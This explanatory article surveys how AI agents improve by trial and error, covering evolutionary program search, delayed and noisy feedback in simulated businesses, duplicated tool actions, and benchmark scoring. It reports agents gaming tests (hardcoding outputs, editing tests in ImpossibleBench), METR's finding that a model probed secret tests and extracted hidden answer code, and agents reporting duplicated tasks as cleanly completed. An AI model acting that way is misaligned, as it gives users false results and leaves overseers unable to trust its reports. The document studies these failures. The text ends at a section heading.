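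Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, train an agent to recover from errors before it is put to work. They collect successful and failed attempts at the same tasks from nine models and derive rules for recovering from common errors. They return the environment to the moment just before a mistake, show the model the relevant rule and let it continue. If it succeeds, they delete the rule from the record and train an 8-billion-parameter model on what remains, so that it learns to recover without being told how. The trained model did better than comparable ones on five sets of tool-use tasks. Its improvement comes from failures in training, many of them by other models, and its parameters do not change when it fails at a user's task.

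## What can evolutionary search find without foresight?

Unlike an agent that learns from a failed attempt, evolutionary search doesn't have to work out what went wrong. It tries a change, measures whether the result is better and builds on whatever scores well. In the same way, a pigeon breeder can breed faster birds without knowing what makes a bird fast.

When a language model makes the changes, the search usually runs on computer programs:

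1. A person writes a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which runs a program and gives it a score.
2. The system stores each program with its score.
3. It picks a parent from the store, usually one with a high score, and often a few others as examples.
4. It shows these programs to the model and asks for a changed version.
5. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
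6. The system discards the program if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise adds it to the store. Then it returns to step 3.

Nothing in this loop has to predict whether a change will help, because the evaluator finds out.

### A set of 512 lists

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, established the approach. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A cap set is a collection of lists of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to 0 in every position, counting 3 and 6 as 0. With two digits, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 02 would break it, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 0 in the first position and 3 in the second.

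The aim is to find the largest cap set. Mathematicians know the answer only for up to six digits. There are around $3^{1600}$ possibilities with eight digits, far too many to try.

The researchers wrote most of the program, which starts with an empty collection and repeatedly adds the highest-priority list that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch changed only the function that assigns priorities, and the first version of that function gave every list the same priority. If the program settles ties by taking the lowest number first, it then collects exactly the lists with no 2 in them. For lists of eight digits, that is 256 lists.

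FunSearch found a priority function that builds a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any that mathematicians knew. The paper's results took about a million samples from a code-writing model. In the winning function, a list's priority depends partly on whether the same digit appears at matching distances from its start and its end. The researchers noticed this symmetry in the code and used it to write out the construction by hand. The model only had to propose the symmetry at some point, without predicting that it would help, because the search selected functions by their scores.

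A search that always copies its best program can fill up with near-identical programs and get stuck. FunSearch therefore splits its store of programs into "islands" that evolve separately. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from one of the remaining islands.

### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's next system of this kind was AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). It can change whole files of several hundred lines and typically needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. A small, fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's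 1969 method.

In a larger study, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (November 2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most, improved on several and fell short on others.

In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that searched for an answer instead of producing one directly. Each program got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow request to the language model could therefore lead to millions of quick numerical trials. Programs that searched widely tended to do well early in a run, and programs that made fine adjustments did well later.

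The choice of score mattered a great deal. When the problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another, the search went faster and further with a score based on the distances between them than with a count of touching pairs. The distance score rises steadily as two cylinders move closer together, while the count changes only when they meet. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but would have taken too much time and effort to find otherwise. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

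### Where the foresight comes from

Evolution in nature works on random mutations, but a random change to a program's text would nearly always break it. A language model proposes changes that make sense as code, and it has been trained on the standard methods for many kinds of problem. On one fairly easy problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many requests as an expensive one but still cost less, because its prices were 15 to 30 times lower. On a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

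Evolutionary search also depends on people, who choose the problem, the evaluator and the starting program, and often add advice. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem.

In one task, AlphaEvolve had to find a small set of points with a certain geometric property in a grid of $q^2$ points. Without a hint, it found sets that left out on the order of $q \log q$ points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, but not how to do it. It soon found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually sets that left out the full number. Being told that better answers exist seems to have changed what the model tried.

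Setting up a mathematical problem took no more than a few hours on average, perhaps because such problems come with a precise definition of a good answer. In other fields, defining the score can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it to valid solutions. The results may also need checking. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, a mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert to certify it.

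A better formulation of the problem can also help more than a better search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, studied a mathematical bound where lower is better. AlphaEvolve and every other method they tried had improved it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20.

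### How much does the evolution add?

AlphaEvolve's successes do not show that it needs all its parts, since the same model and people might have done as well with a simpler search. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two baselines. The first, plain sampling, asks a model for many programs from scratch and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, each time showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without error, and uses scores only at the end to pick the best program.

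The researchers compared the two baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system with several elaborate ways of choosing parents and keeping its programs varied. On nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with $20 for each, the first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve beat both on three. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of the small differences may be luck. Both baselines also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems.

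Hints can also make a method look better than it is. The standard instructions that ShinkaEvolve uses for packing circles include expert advice, such as putting larger circles in the middle. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known score in all three runs with that advice, and in one of three runs with minimal instructions.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, published that September, kept the score but removed almost everything else. Their method stores a single program. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 changed versions of it, and the best one replaces it if it scores at least as well. They tried this on three of AlphaEvolve's problems with open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters:

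- fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible
- a problem of Erdős's, about how small the worst overlap between a function and shifted copies of its complement can be
- finding a set of whole numbers that has many more distinct differences than distinct sums

The table lists their best results alongside those of Gideoni and colleagues. It also includes the 11-dimensional kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size.

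| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve, $20 | Fresh samples, $20 | Random examples in rounds, $20 | Hill Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 |
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.38092 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.38090 |
| Sums and differences (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 |
| Kissing number (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 | not tested |

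Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve's published score by about 0.005% on the circles and 0.007% on the Erdős problem, but fell 4% short on the sets. The circle result took 14 rounds of 512 programs and under five hours on eight graphics processors.

These margins are too small to rank the methods. The previous published record for the circles differs from Hill Sampling's only in the eighth decimal place, so all the methods are probably close to the best possible packing. Beck and colleagues also put AlphaEvolve's score in their standard instructions as the target, while AlphaEvolve had no such target. Knowing what was possible helped a lot in the geometric example above and may have helped here. On the kissing number, AlphaEvolve is far ahead of the $20 methods, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the gap doesn't show that its way of searching was better.

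On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues tried more complicated versions of the same method. They tried keeping several good programs, adding deliberately different ones, running separate populations and showing the model what its program had printed. None of these gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. Keeping the best program helped on the circles, where only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores, but it made no significant difference on the sets.

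Some evidence supports doing more than keeping good programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that FunSearch did better when the model saw two earlier programs instead of one, with diminishing returns after that. Georgiev and colleagues found that a run using only the strongest models could do worse than one that sometimes used a cheaper model, perhaps because the cheaper model added variety. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces another open-source system with islands, reports that it outperformed ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems under matched budgets. That comparison suggests that the design of the search matters, but it cannot show which part made the difference. Keeping good programs has the best support so far, and the value of anything more seems to depend on the problem and the model.

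Keeping each improvement should help a search the way the clicks helped with the lock. If a record-breaking program needs five independent improvements, and the model makes the next one in one answer out of 50, a search that keeps them needs about 250 answers. Only about one fresh answer in 300 million would contain all five. The baselines do far better than one in 300 million, so the model must often make several improvements at once. A model that already knows a good way to pack circles can write most of the program in one answer, which leaves little for evolution to improve.

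### Inside 121 runs

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, May 2026) examines what happens during a search. Its EvoTrace collection records 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, with five models. Each run had 100 rounds on one of six mathematical tasks or ten programming-contest problems.

The most common kind of change was adjusting a constant, such as a step size, but some rarer kinds were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were about 3.6 times as high when a change added or removed an outside software library, and about 1.6 times as high when it replaced a main part of the algorithm. The first figure is rough because only 104 changes involved a library.

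The systems also repeated themselves, which can easily happen when a system remembers scores but not what it has already tried. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added restored something it had deleted earlier. The paper's summary describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to the appendix the 30% also includes changes to comments and lines where only a number differs. The share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs. One run replaced the constant 0.99992 with 0.99988, restored it within five rounds, deleted it again and later restored it a second time.

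The line of descent from the starting program to the best one had a median of six steps in mathematics and four in the contests, so most of the 100 rounds contributed nothing to the final program. The mathematical runs typically found their best program about three-quarters of the way through, and the contest runs about halfway.

Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the late progress came only from tuning constants. They took programs from the middle of the runs and had a conventional optimiser try 24 settings of each program's constants, leaving everything else unchanged. The tuned program matched or beat the full run's best result in 13 of the 15 cases they compared, which suggests that a language model is an inefficient way to tune constants. In one geometry task, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886.

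### Gains that disappeared

In the programming contests, public tests give a score during the search and private tests decide the final rating. Pelleriti and colleagues compared the starting and final programs from 30 runs on the private tests. Nine runs had improved, nine had got worse and twelve were unchanged, although the programs' public scores had been rising. (The study's problem-by-problem results imply slightly different totals, but also show nine losses.) On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

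Some of this would happen even if no program exploited a peculiarity of the public tests. Suppose a search produces 100 equally good programs, and each score is off by a random amount. The highest score will, on average, be about 2.5 standard deviations above the program's true score. The search then records that score as progress and builds on that program.

Gideoni and colleagues saw the same thing when they used search to design agents that answer competition mathematics questions. The designs that looked best during the search lost more than 10% of their accuracy on new questions and did worse than a simple majority vote. Retesting the most promising fifth of the designs on more questions led to a better choice.

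Circle packing doesn't have this problem, because the evaluator can calculate the sum of the radii exactly and the task stays the same from one test to the next.

### Problems with no partial credit

Evolutionary search works best when the score is exact, takes little compute, and can improve in small steps. A proof checker is exact, but it rejects a nearly finished proof just as it rejects a useless one. The search therefore has no basis for keeping the nearly finished proof, and it amounts to repeated sampling with added overhead.

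People can sometimes devise a way to give partial credit, as they did by measuring the distances between cylinders. Gideoni and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which code evolution proved open theorems, and a very simple version was competitive with AlphaEvolve. So code evolution can find some proofs, but someone has to find a way to tell a promising failure from a useless one.

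A score with partial credit can still lead the search to the wrong place. In the problem about sums and differences, Beck and colleagues used a starting program that looked for sets of whole numbers below 250. The best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions, so small improvements to a set below 250 may never produce one. All the methods they tried on this problem stopped at the same top score, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's. In a separate run without the starting program, they told the model roughly how large and how sparse a good set would be, and the search reached 99%. That run also used a different model and a longer time limit, so the hint may not account for all of the gain.

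## What happens when feedback is late, noisy or wrong?

Evolutionary search goes wrong when its score doesn't reflect the goal, and so does an agent that trusts a bad result. The evaluators in the last section were mostly quick and exact, but agents working for a company or on the internet often get worse feedback. A result may arrive weeks after the action, vary by chance, be wrong, or not show whether the action took effect.

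### Late feedback

An agent that can check its work in a minute has time for 1,440 trials a day, one after another. If the check takes a week, it has time for 52 a year. It can run more trials in parallel, but those trials can't use each other's results.

Delay also makes a result harder to interpret. Suppose an agent buys 20 kinds of fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler every morning, and a restaurant that gets poor deliveries starts to order less three weeks later. The cause could be any of about 420 earlier purchases, or a quiet season. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem in language model training, describes it as growing with the length of a run, which can exceed 100 turns for an agent.

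*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a wholesaler that supplies walk-in shoppers and six restaurants and caterers. An agent does the buying for 90 days. When shelves are empty, sales records understate demand because they omit shoppers who left with nothing. In most of the tasks, customers who receive less than they ordered also cut their later orders, and after three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of their business. The agent can protect these orders with a standing instruction to buy missing goods locally, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

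Sixteen models made 859 runs. Only three of the models earned more on average than a fixed rule that buys enough to cover known orders and recent demand. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749 per run, compared with $6,412 for the rule and $10,795 for a script that follows wholesalers' usual practices.

Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models in detail. In 323 runs where customers reacted to short deliveries, the agent connected falling orders with its own shortfalls 69 times (21.4%). In 12 of those 69 runs (3.7% of all 323), it also protected all six customers within three mornings. These shares probably understate how well the agents did, since an agent that protected its customers from the start had no falling orders to explain. But even agents that made the connection usually failed to act on it quickly. On day 33 of another run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed weak demand for the falling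 orders, and it didn't turn on protection until day 71.

The agents also often failed to act on their own forecasts. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent wrote down how much it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days but kept ordering too little, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

The models with the most protection had put it in place early. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon was protecting all its customers' orders and Astra 93.5%. After that, no model showed a reliable rise in protection attributable to losing customers. The agents may have learned something early on, but they seem to have gained more from anticipating the problem than from reacting to it.

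Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, gave agents $1 million to run a simulated software company for 500 days. They ran each of 16 models three times, and only three models ever finished above the starting balance. Claude Fable 5 had the best run, ending with $12.6 million, while a fixed strategy with no language model reached $15.8 million. That comparison favours the fixed strategy, because the researchers chose its settings by testing a range of them in repeated simulations, whereas each agent had to learn the business while running it.

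Chen and colleagues also asked the agents to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were much more accurate in the early weeks than three models that went bankrupt, which fits the idea that foresight helps when feedback is late. When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still ended below its starting balance, so delay is not the only difficulty.

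Agents have also struggled to run other simulated businesses. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a startup for a simulated year, and only three consistently finished with more than their starting capital. *RetailBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated shop, lists incomplete evidence gathering among their recurring failures.

A simulator can shorten the delay because, unlike a real wholesaler, it can restore any past day. Bansal and colleagues restored mornings late in the quarter and had a smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, finish the quarter four times from each. They then trained the model to favour continuations that earned more than the original run. In a business it had never seen, the trained model withdrew protection from customers an average of once per run, down from 5.8 times before training.

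### Noisy feedback

Profit was also about $1,500 higher per run after the training, but the standard error was $1,133, so the gain could be luck. The test had only 12 runs of each version, and it would have needed about 28 of each for a gain of this size to stand out from the noise.

An agent faces the same problem whenever it compares two versions of something. Suppose one version of a program succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%. The number of trials each version needs is roughly

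$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 allow a 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and give an 80% chance of detecting one that does. This comes to about 385 trials of each version, and a slightly more exact calculation gives just under 390. At a minute per trial, the whole comparison takes 13 hours. At a week per trial, it takes 15 years.

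Agents often run far fewer trials. With five trials of each version, the better one scores higher only half the time, the two tie 24% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 26% of the time. An agent that keeps the winner after each comparison will therefore often keep the worse version, and its best recorded score will be partly due to luck, as in the programming-contest runs in the last section.

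Noise also affects software tests. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. If a program has 200 tests and each independently fails by chance one time in 200, a correct program passes them all only 37% of the time. An agent that treats every failure as a bug will edit code that works.

An agent can rerun a failed test before changing anything, but if it keeps rerunning until the test passes, it may accept a faulty program. A faulty program that passes one run in five has about an even chance of passing at least once in three runs. If a fault appears in one run out of five, an agent needs about 14 passes in a row to be reasonably sure of having fixed it.

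Tests of the agents are noisy too. In *CEO-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol ended one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, which favors models with widely varying results. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which agents run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and the headline score is the average of five runs.

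A careful agent can get by with fewer trials if it gives both versions the same conditions. When the results of the two versions have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference between them is

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result. With a correlation of 0.9, the comparison needs a tenth as many trials. A coding agent can often arrange this by running both versions on the same inputs with the same random seed. A live business never has the same week twice.

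### Actions that succeed but report an error

Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer, and the connection times out. The request may have got lost, the charge may have gone through without the reply coming back, or the request may still be in transit. If the agent tries again, the customer pays twice unless the first request got lost.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on such problems in September 2026, using six simulated services that included billing, email and software deployment. The tasks required every action to happen exactly once, and a hidden record showed what each service had done. The table gives the share of runs in which the six strongest models duplicated an action.

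| What happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action took effect and the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The action took effect but the service reported an error | A server error | 8% |
| The request was still in transit and took effect 90 seconds later | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

The strong models do well after a lost reply because they check whether the action went through before they retry. If the charge is already on the customer's account, they don't submit it again. The two weakest models that Li included in the pooled results duplicated the action in 18% of these runs. Checking doesn't help while the request is still in transit, because the action hasn't taken effect yet. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees no error and has no reason to check.

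The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. In 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain, so a person reading its report would have had no reason to check.

Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that a task gets done without being duplicated. A lost request and a delayed one look the same to the agent until the delayed one takes effect. An agent that always finishes the task when a request is lost must eventually resend it, so it will also resend a request that is late enough. If the agent always finishes within time $T$, and changes take time $\lambda$ to show up in the records, any delay longer than $T + \lambda$ produces a duplicate.

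If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long before checking. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour led to exactly one action in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

The reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so that the service ignores repeats with the same label. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, the agents attached one in 98% of runs without a reminder. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% after a late request, and from 74% to 7% after a double delivery. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first request or changed it when they retried. These services were simulated, and real ones may fail in other ways.

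A harness can also make things worse by automatically retrying failed requests without telling the model. This reduced the share of runs with no duplicates and no missing actions from 72% to 50%. Agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check what had happened (13%) than when they did (about 30%). When they couldn't check, the strong models usually asked a person who could find out.

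*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, August 2026) tested a harness that checks the current state before it allows a retry. The study used one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated office tasks. When faults were frequent, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. But the comparison agent was told to retry without checking and to leave off keys, so most users would see a smaller improvement. Li tried a version of this method and found that it added almost nothing for strong models, which already check.

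In a separate run, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tested an agent that checked but never retried. It completed about 80% of its tasks, compared with 72% for the agent that checked and then retried, and it duplicated fewer actions. The difference may be chance, but a retry carries a risk even after a check, since it gives the agent another opportunity to duplicate an action.

### Tests that reject right answers

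A test can also give a clear, prompt and consistent answer that is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which many developers used to measure coding agents, had many such tests. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended abandoning the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

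OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions. Those tasks make up 16% of the whole set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, not far above the best model. OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions.

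OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. By July, it had audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Over eight months, the pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of those tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. It may pass them because some tests are too lenient, or because it has memorized or guessed what a faulty test requires.

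A wrong rejection can lead an agent that works by retrying to change correct code, as well as lower its score. Suppose the request is for a function that counts a shop's pages, and the tests call it `page_total`, a name that isn't in the request. The agent's first version works but has another name, so it fails. If the error message includes the expected name, the agent can fix this in seconds. If the message shows only that the test failed, the agent will probably start changing a correct formula.

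### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent that retries against a weak test tends to produce work that passes but is still wrong, because passing the test is easier than doing everything the user wanted. The agent stops at the first pass, so it has no reason to look for remaining faults.

Random errors by a verifier let wrong answers through, as described in the section on sampling. The problem gets worse when an agent reads its error messages, because it learns more about the test from each one. If the output shows that the test expected 3 and got 2, the agent can correct the formula, or it can add a line that returns 3 for that one input. The added line always makes that test pass, and the agent can write it without understanding the problem.

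An agent is most likely to pass by a shortcut on tasks it cannot actually solve. Suppose it has no chance of a real solution, but on each attempt there is a 5% chance that it takes a shortcut that passes. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. An agent limited to one attempt would report failure 95% of the time.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured how often agents satisfy wrong tests instead of the written request in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered the tests in existing sets of tasks, including SWE-bench, to contradict the request. An agent could pass only by violating the request, for example by editing the tests or redefining what it means for two values to be equal. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one such set. This figure doesn't measure how often it cheats on ordinary tasks, where it usually has an honest way to pass. Newer models may behave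 differently.

Hiding the tests from the agents nearly stopped the cheating, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. This is a hard trade-off for trial and error, because detailed feedback helps an agent both fix real mistakes and fake solutions.

Strong checks reduce the problem but don't remove it. The agents porting Bun used empty functions to get past the compiler. They got the reward for passing immediately, but the missing code would have shown up only when the tests ran.

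### Gathering better evidence

*Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (Su, 2026) proposes that agents act to make feedback clearer, for instance by strengthening or removing one factor and comparing the results.

One of the wholesale agents, Gemini 4 Argon, did something like this. It protected two of its six customers on day 2. On day 10, it found that those two had kept ordering as before, while the other four customers' orders had fallen by nearly half. It protected the remaining four that morning. The comparison showed what had caused the drop, because a quiet season would have affected all six. The agent also got feedback sooner by using early changes in orders instead of waiting for the quarter's profit.

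A better model can do a lot to overcome late and noisy feedback if there is some early sign of the outcome and it can run enough trials, but it can't make a slow process finish sooner. When a result is ambiguous, a better model will check, wait or ask a person, but it can't work out by reasoning whether a request is still in transit. For a retry to be safe in that case, the operator of the service has to accept idempotency keys, which let the service recognize a repeated request.

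An agent can partly correct for wrong feedback. It can compare a test with the written request and report that they conflict, which is what a user would want on the impossible tasks. It can also write its own tests. But if the online shop in the earlier example had lacked its test for 25 products, the agent would have had to think of that case itself, which takes the kind of foresight that feedback was supposed to replace.

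## How can tests separate planning ability from retry ability?

An agent that repairs 80% of the faults in a test set scores 80% whether it worked out each repair in advance or made thirty wrong edits before each right one. The difference matters little when tests run in seconds but a great deal when the agent sends payments.

### At least once and every time

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds in at least one of $k$ attempts at the same task. Pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all $k$, which is $p^k$ if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$.

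With $p$ at 70% and eight attempts, pass@8 is 99.99% and pass^8 is 6%. The agent will almost always succeed for a user who can check eight results and keep a good one, but it will rarely meet the needs of a shop that requires it to handle the same request correctly eight times in a row.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulation in which agents handle customer-service requests such as refunds. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only rarely. Two agents with the same score on one attempt can therefore behave very differently over eight:

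| | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Newer models are still inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They scored consistency on each task as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.16 for one that succeeds 70% of the time, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

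All the models had low consistency, and the smaller ones were often at least as consistent as the larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The researchers turned off random word choice where they could, so agents may be even less consistent in ordinary use.

*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. In the "B-divert" group, 11 of the 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 11% of the tasks. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, which means it solved each task either in all three attempts or in none, so retrying did not help.

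A high pass^k does not show that an agent plans, though. Someone who tries every door in a building in order will always find the way out, for a pass^k of 100%, without predicting which door leads outside.

### What counts as one attempt?

Both measures depend on where one attempt ends and the next begins. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated network attack with 32 steps. It reported complete attacks in 3 of 10 runs and later in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, these rates would imply success on about 96.3% and 98.4% of steps, so a small gain on each step could double the number of complete attacks. But with only ten runs each, a gap of three or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The counts also don't show how many failed commands each successful run contained.

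The research group METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

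Retries can raise a model's success rate on tasks at its 50% horizon to 80% or more. If each attempt has an even chance of success, the attempts are independent and a reliable check picks out a success, then at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. The model itself is no better at the task. *Beyond pass@1* also objects that the horizon does not show how much results vary between runs. A model at its 50% horizon could behave like either of the two agents in the table above.

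METR (2026) reported in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how it scored the model's cheating. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
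| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Most of METR's tasks are also too short for such a strong model. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. The intermediate submissions are a problem for a test of planning even when the model is honest, because each one can be an extra attempt that the final score doesn't record.

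### Games without instructions

One way is to lower the score with every try, as the ARC Prize Foundation does in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games it wrote. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In one game, the player carries a symbol around a map and has to change it until it matches another. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

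A trial competition in 2025 showed why scores needed to count actions as well as levels completed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winning program learned by trial and error which clicks changed the picture. It completed 18 levels with 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. Another entry, which used a language model, completed five levels with 11,890 actions. The winner completed more than three times as many levels, but under an early version of the action-based score it led by only 12.6% to 8.0%.

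In the current version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a level that the agent completes is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the agent used. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. In practice the test stops an agent at five times the human figure, where the score has already fallen to 4%.

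A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. An agent that finishes only the first of six levels can score at most 1/21 of the game, or about 5%. The total is the average over all the games. (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the level score at 1.15, while the formula caps the ratio before squaring and so allows 1.32. With the higher cap, quick levels can make up for more slow ones, but an agent still cannot get full marks without finishing every level.)

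An action is a move, click or other input that affects the game. Tool calls, reasoning steps and retries inside the model don't count. An agent can therefore consider a thousand sequences of moves in its reasoning without using any actions, but every move it tries in the game counts. A reset also counts as an action, and it restarts only the current level.

### How good is the human baseline?

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. The baseline for each level is the upper median of the action counts of the players who completed it, which is the higher of the two middle counts when the number of those players is even. If four players finish in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, the upper median is 40, while the ordinary median is 35. ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra uses only the word "median", so it leaves unclear whether an agent that took 38 actions in this example would beat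 the baseline.

The baseline excludes players who gave up. On a level that only two people finished, the slower of the two sets the baseline. The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but it kept any game that at least two of the ten testers fully completed, so an ordinary person may well fail some of them.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

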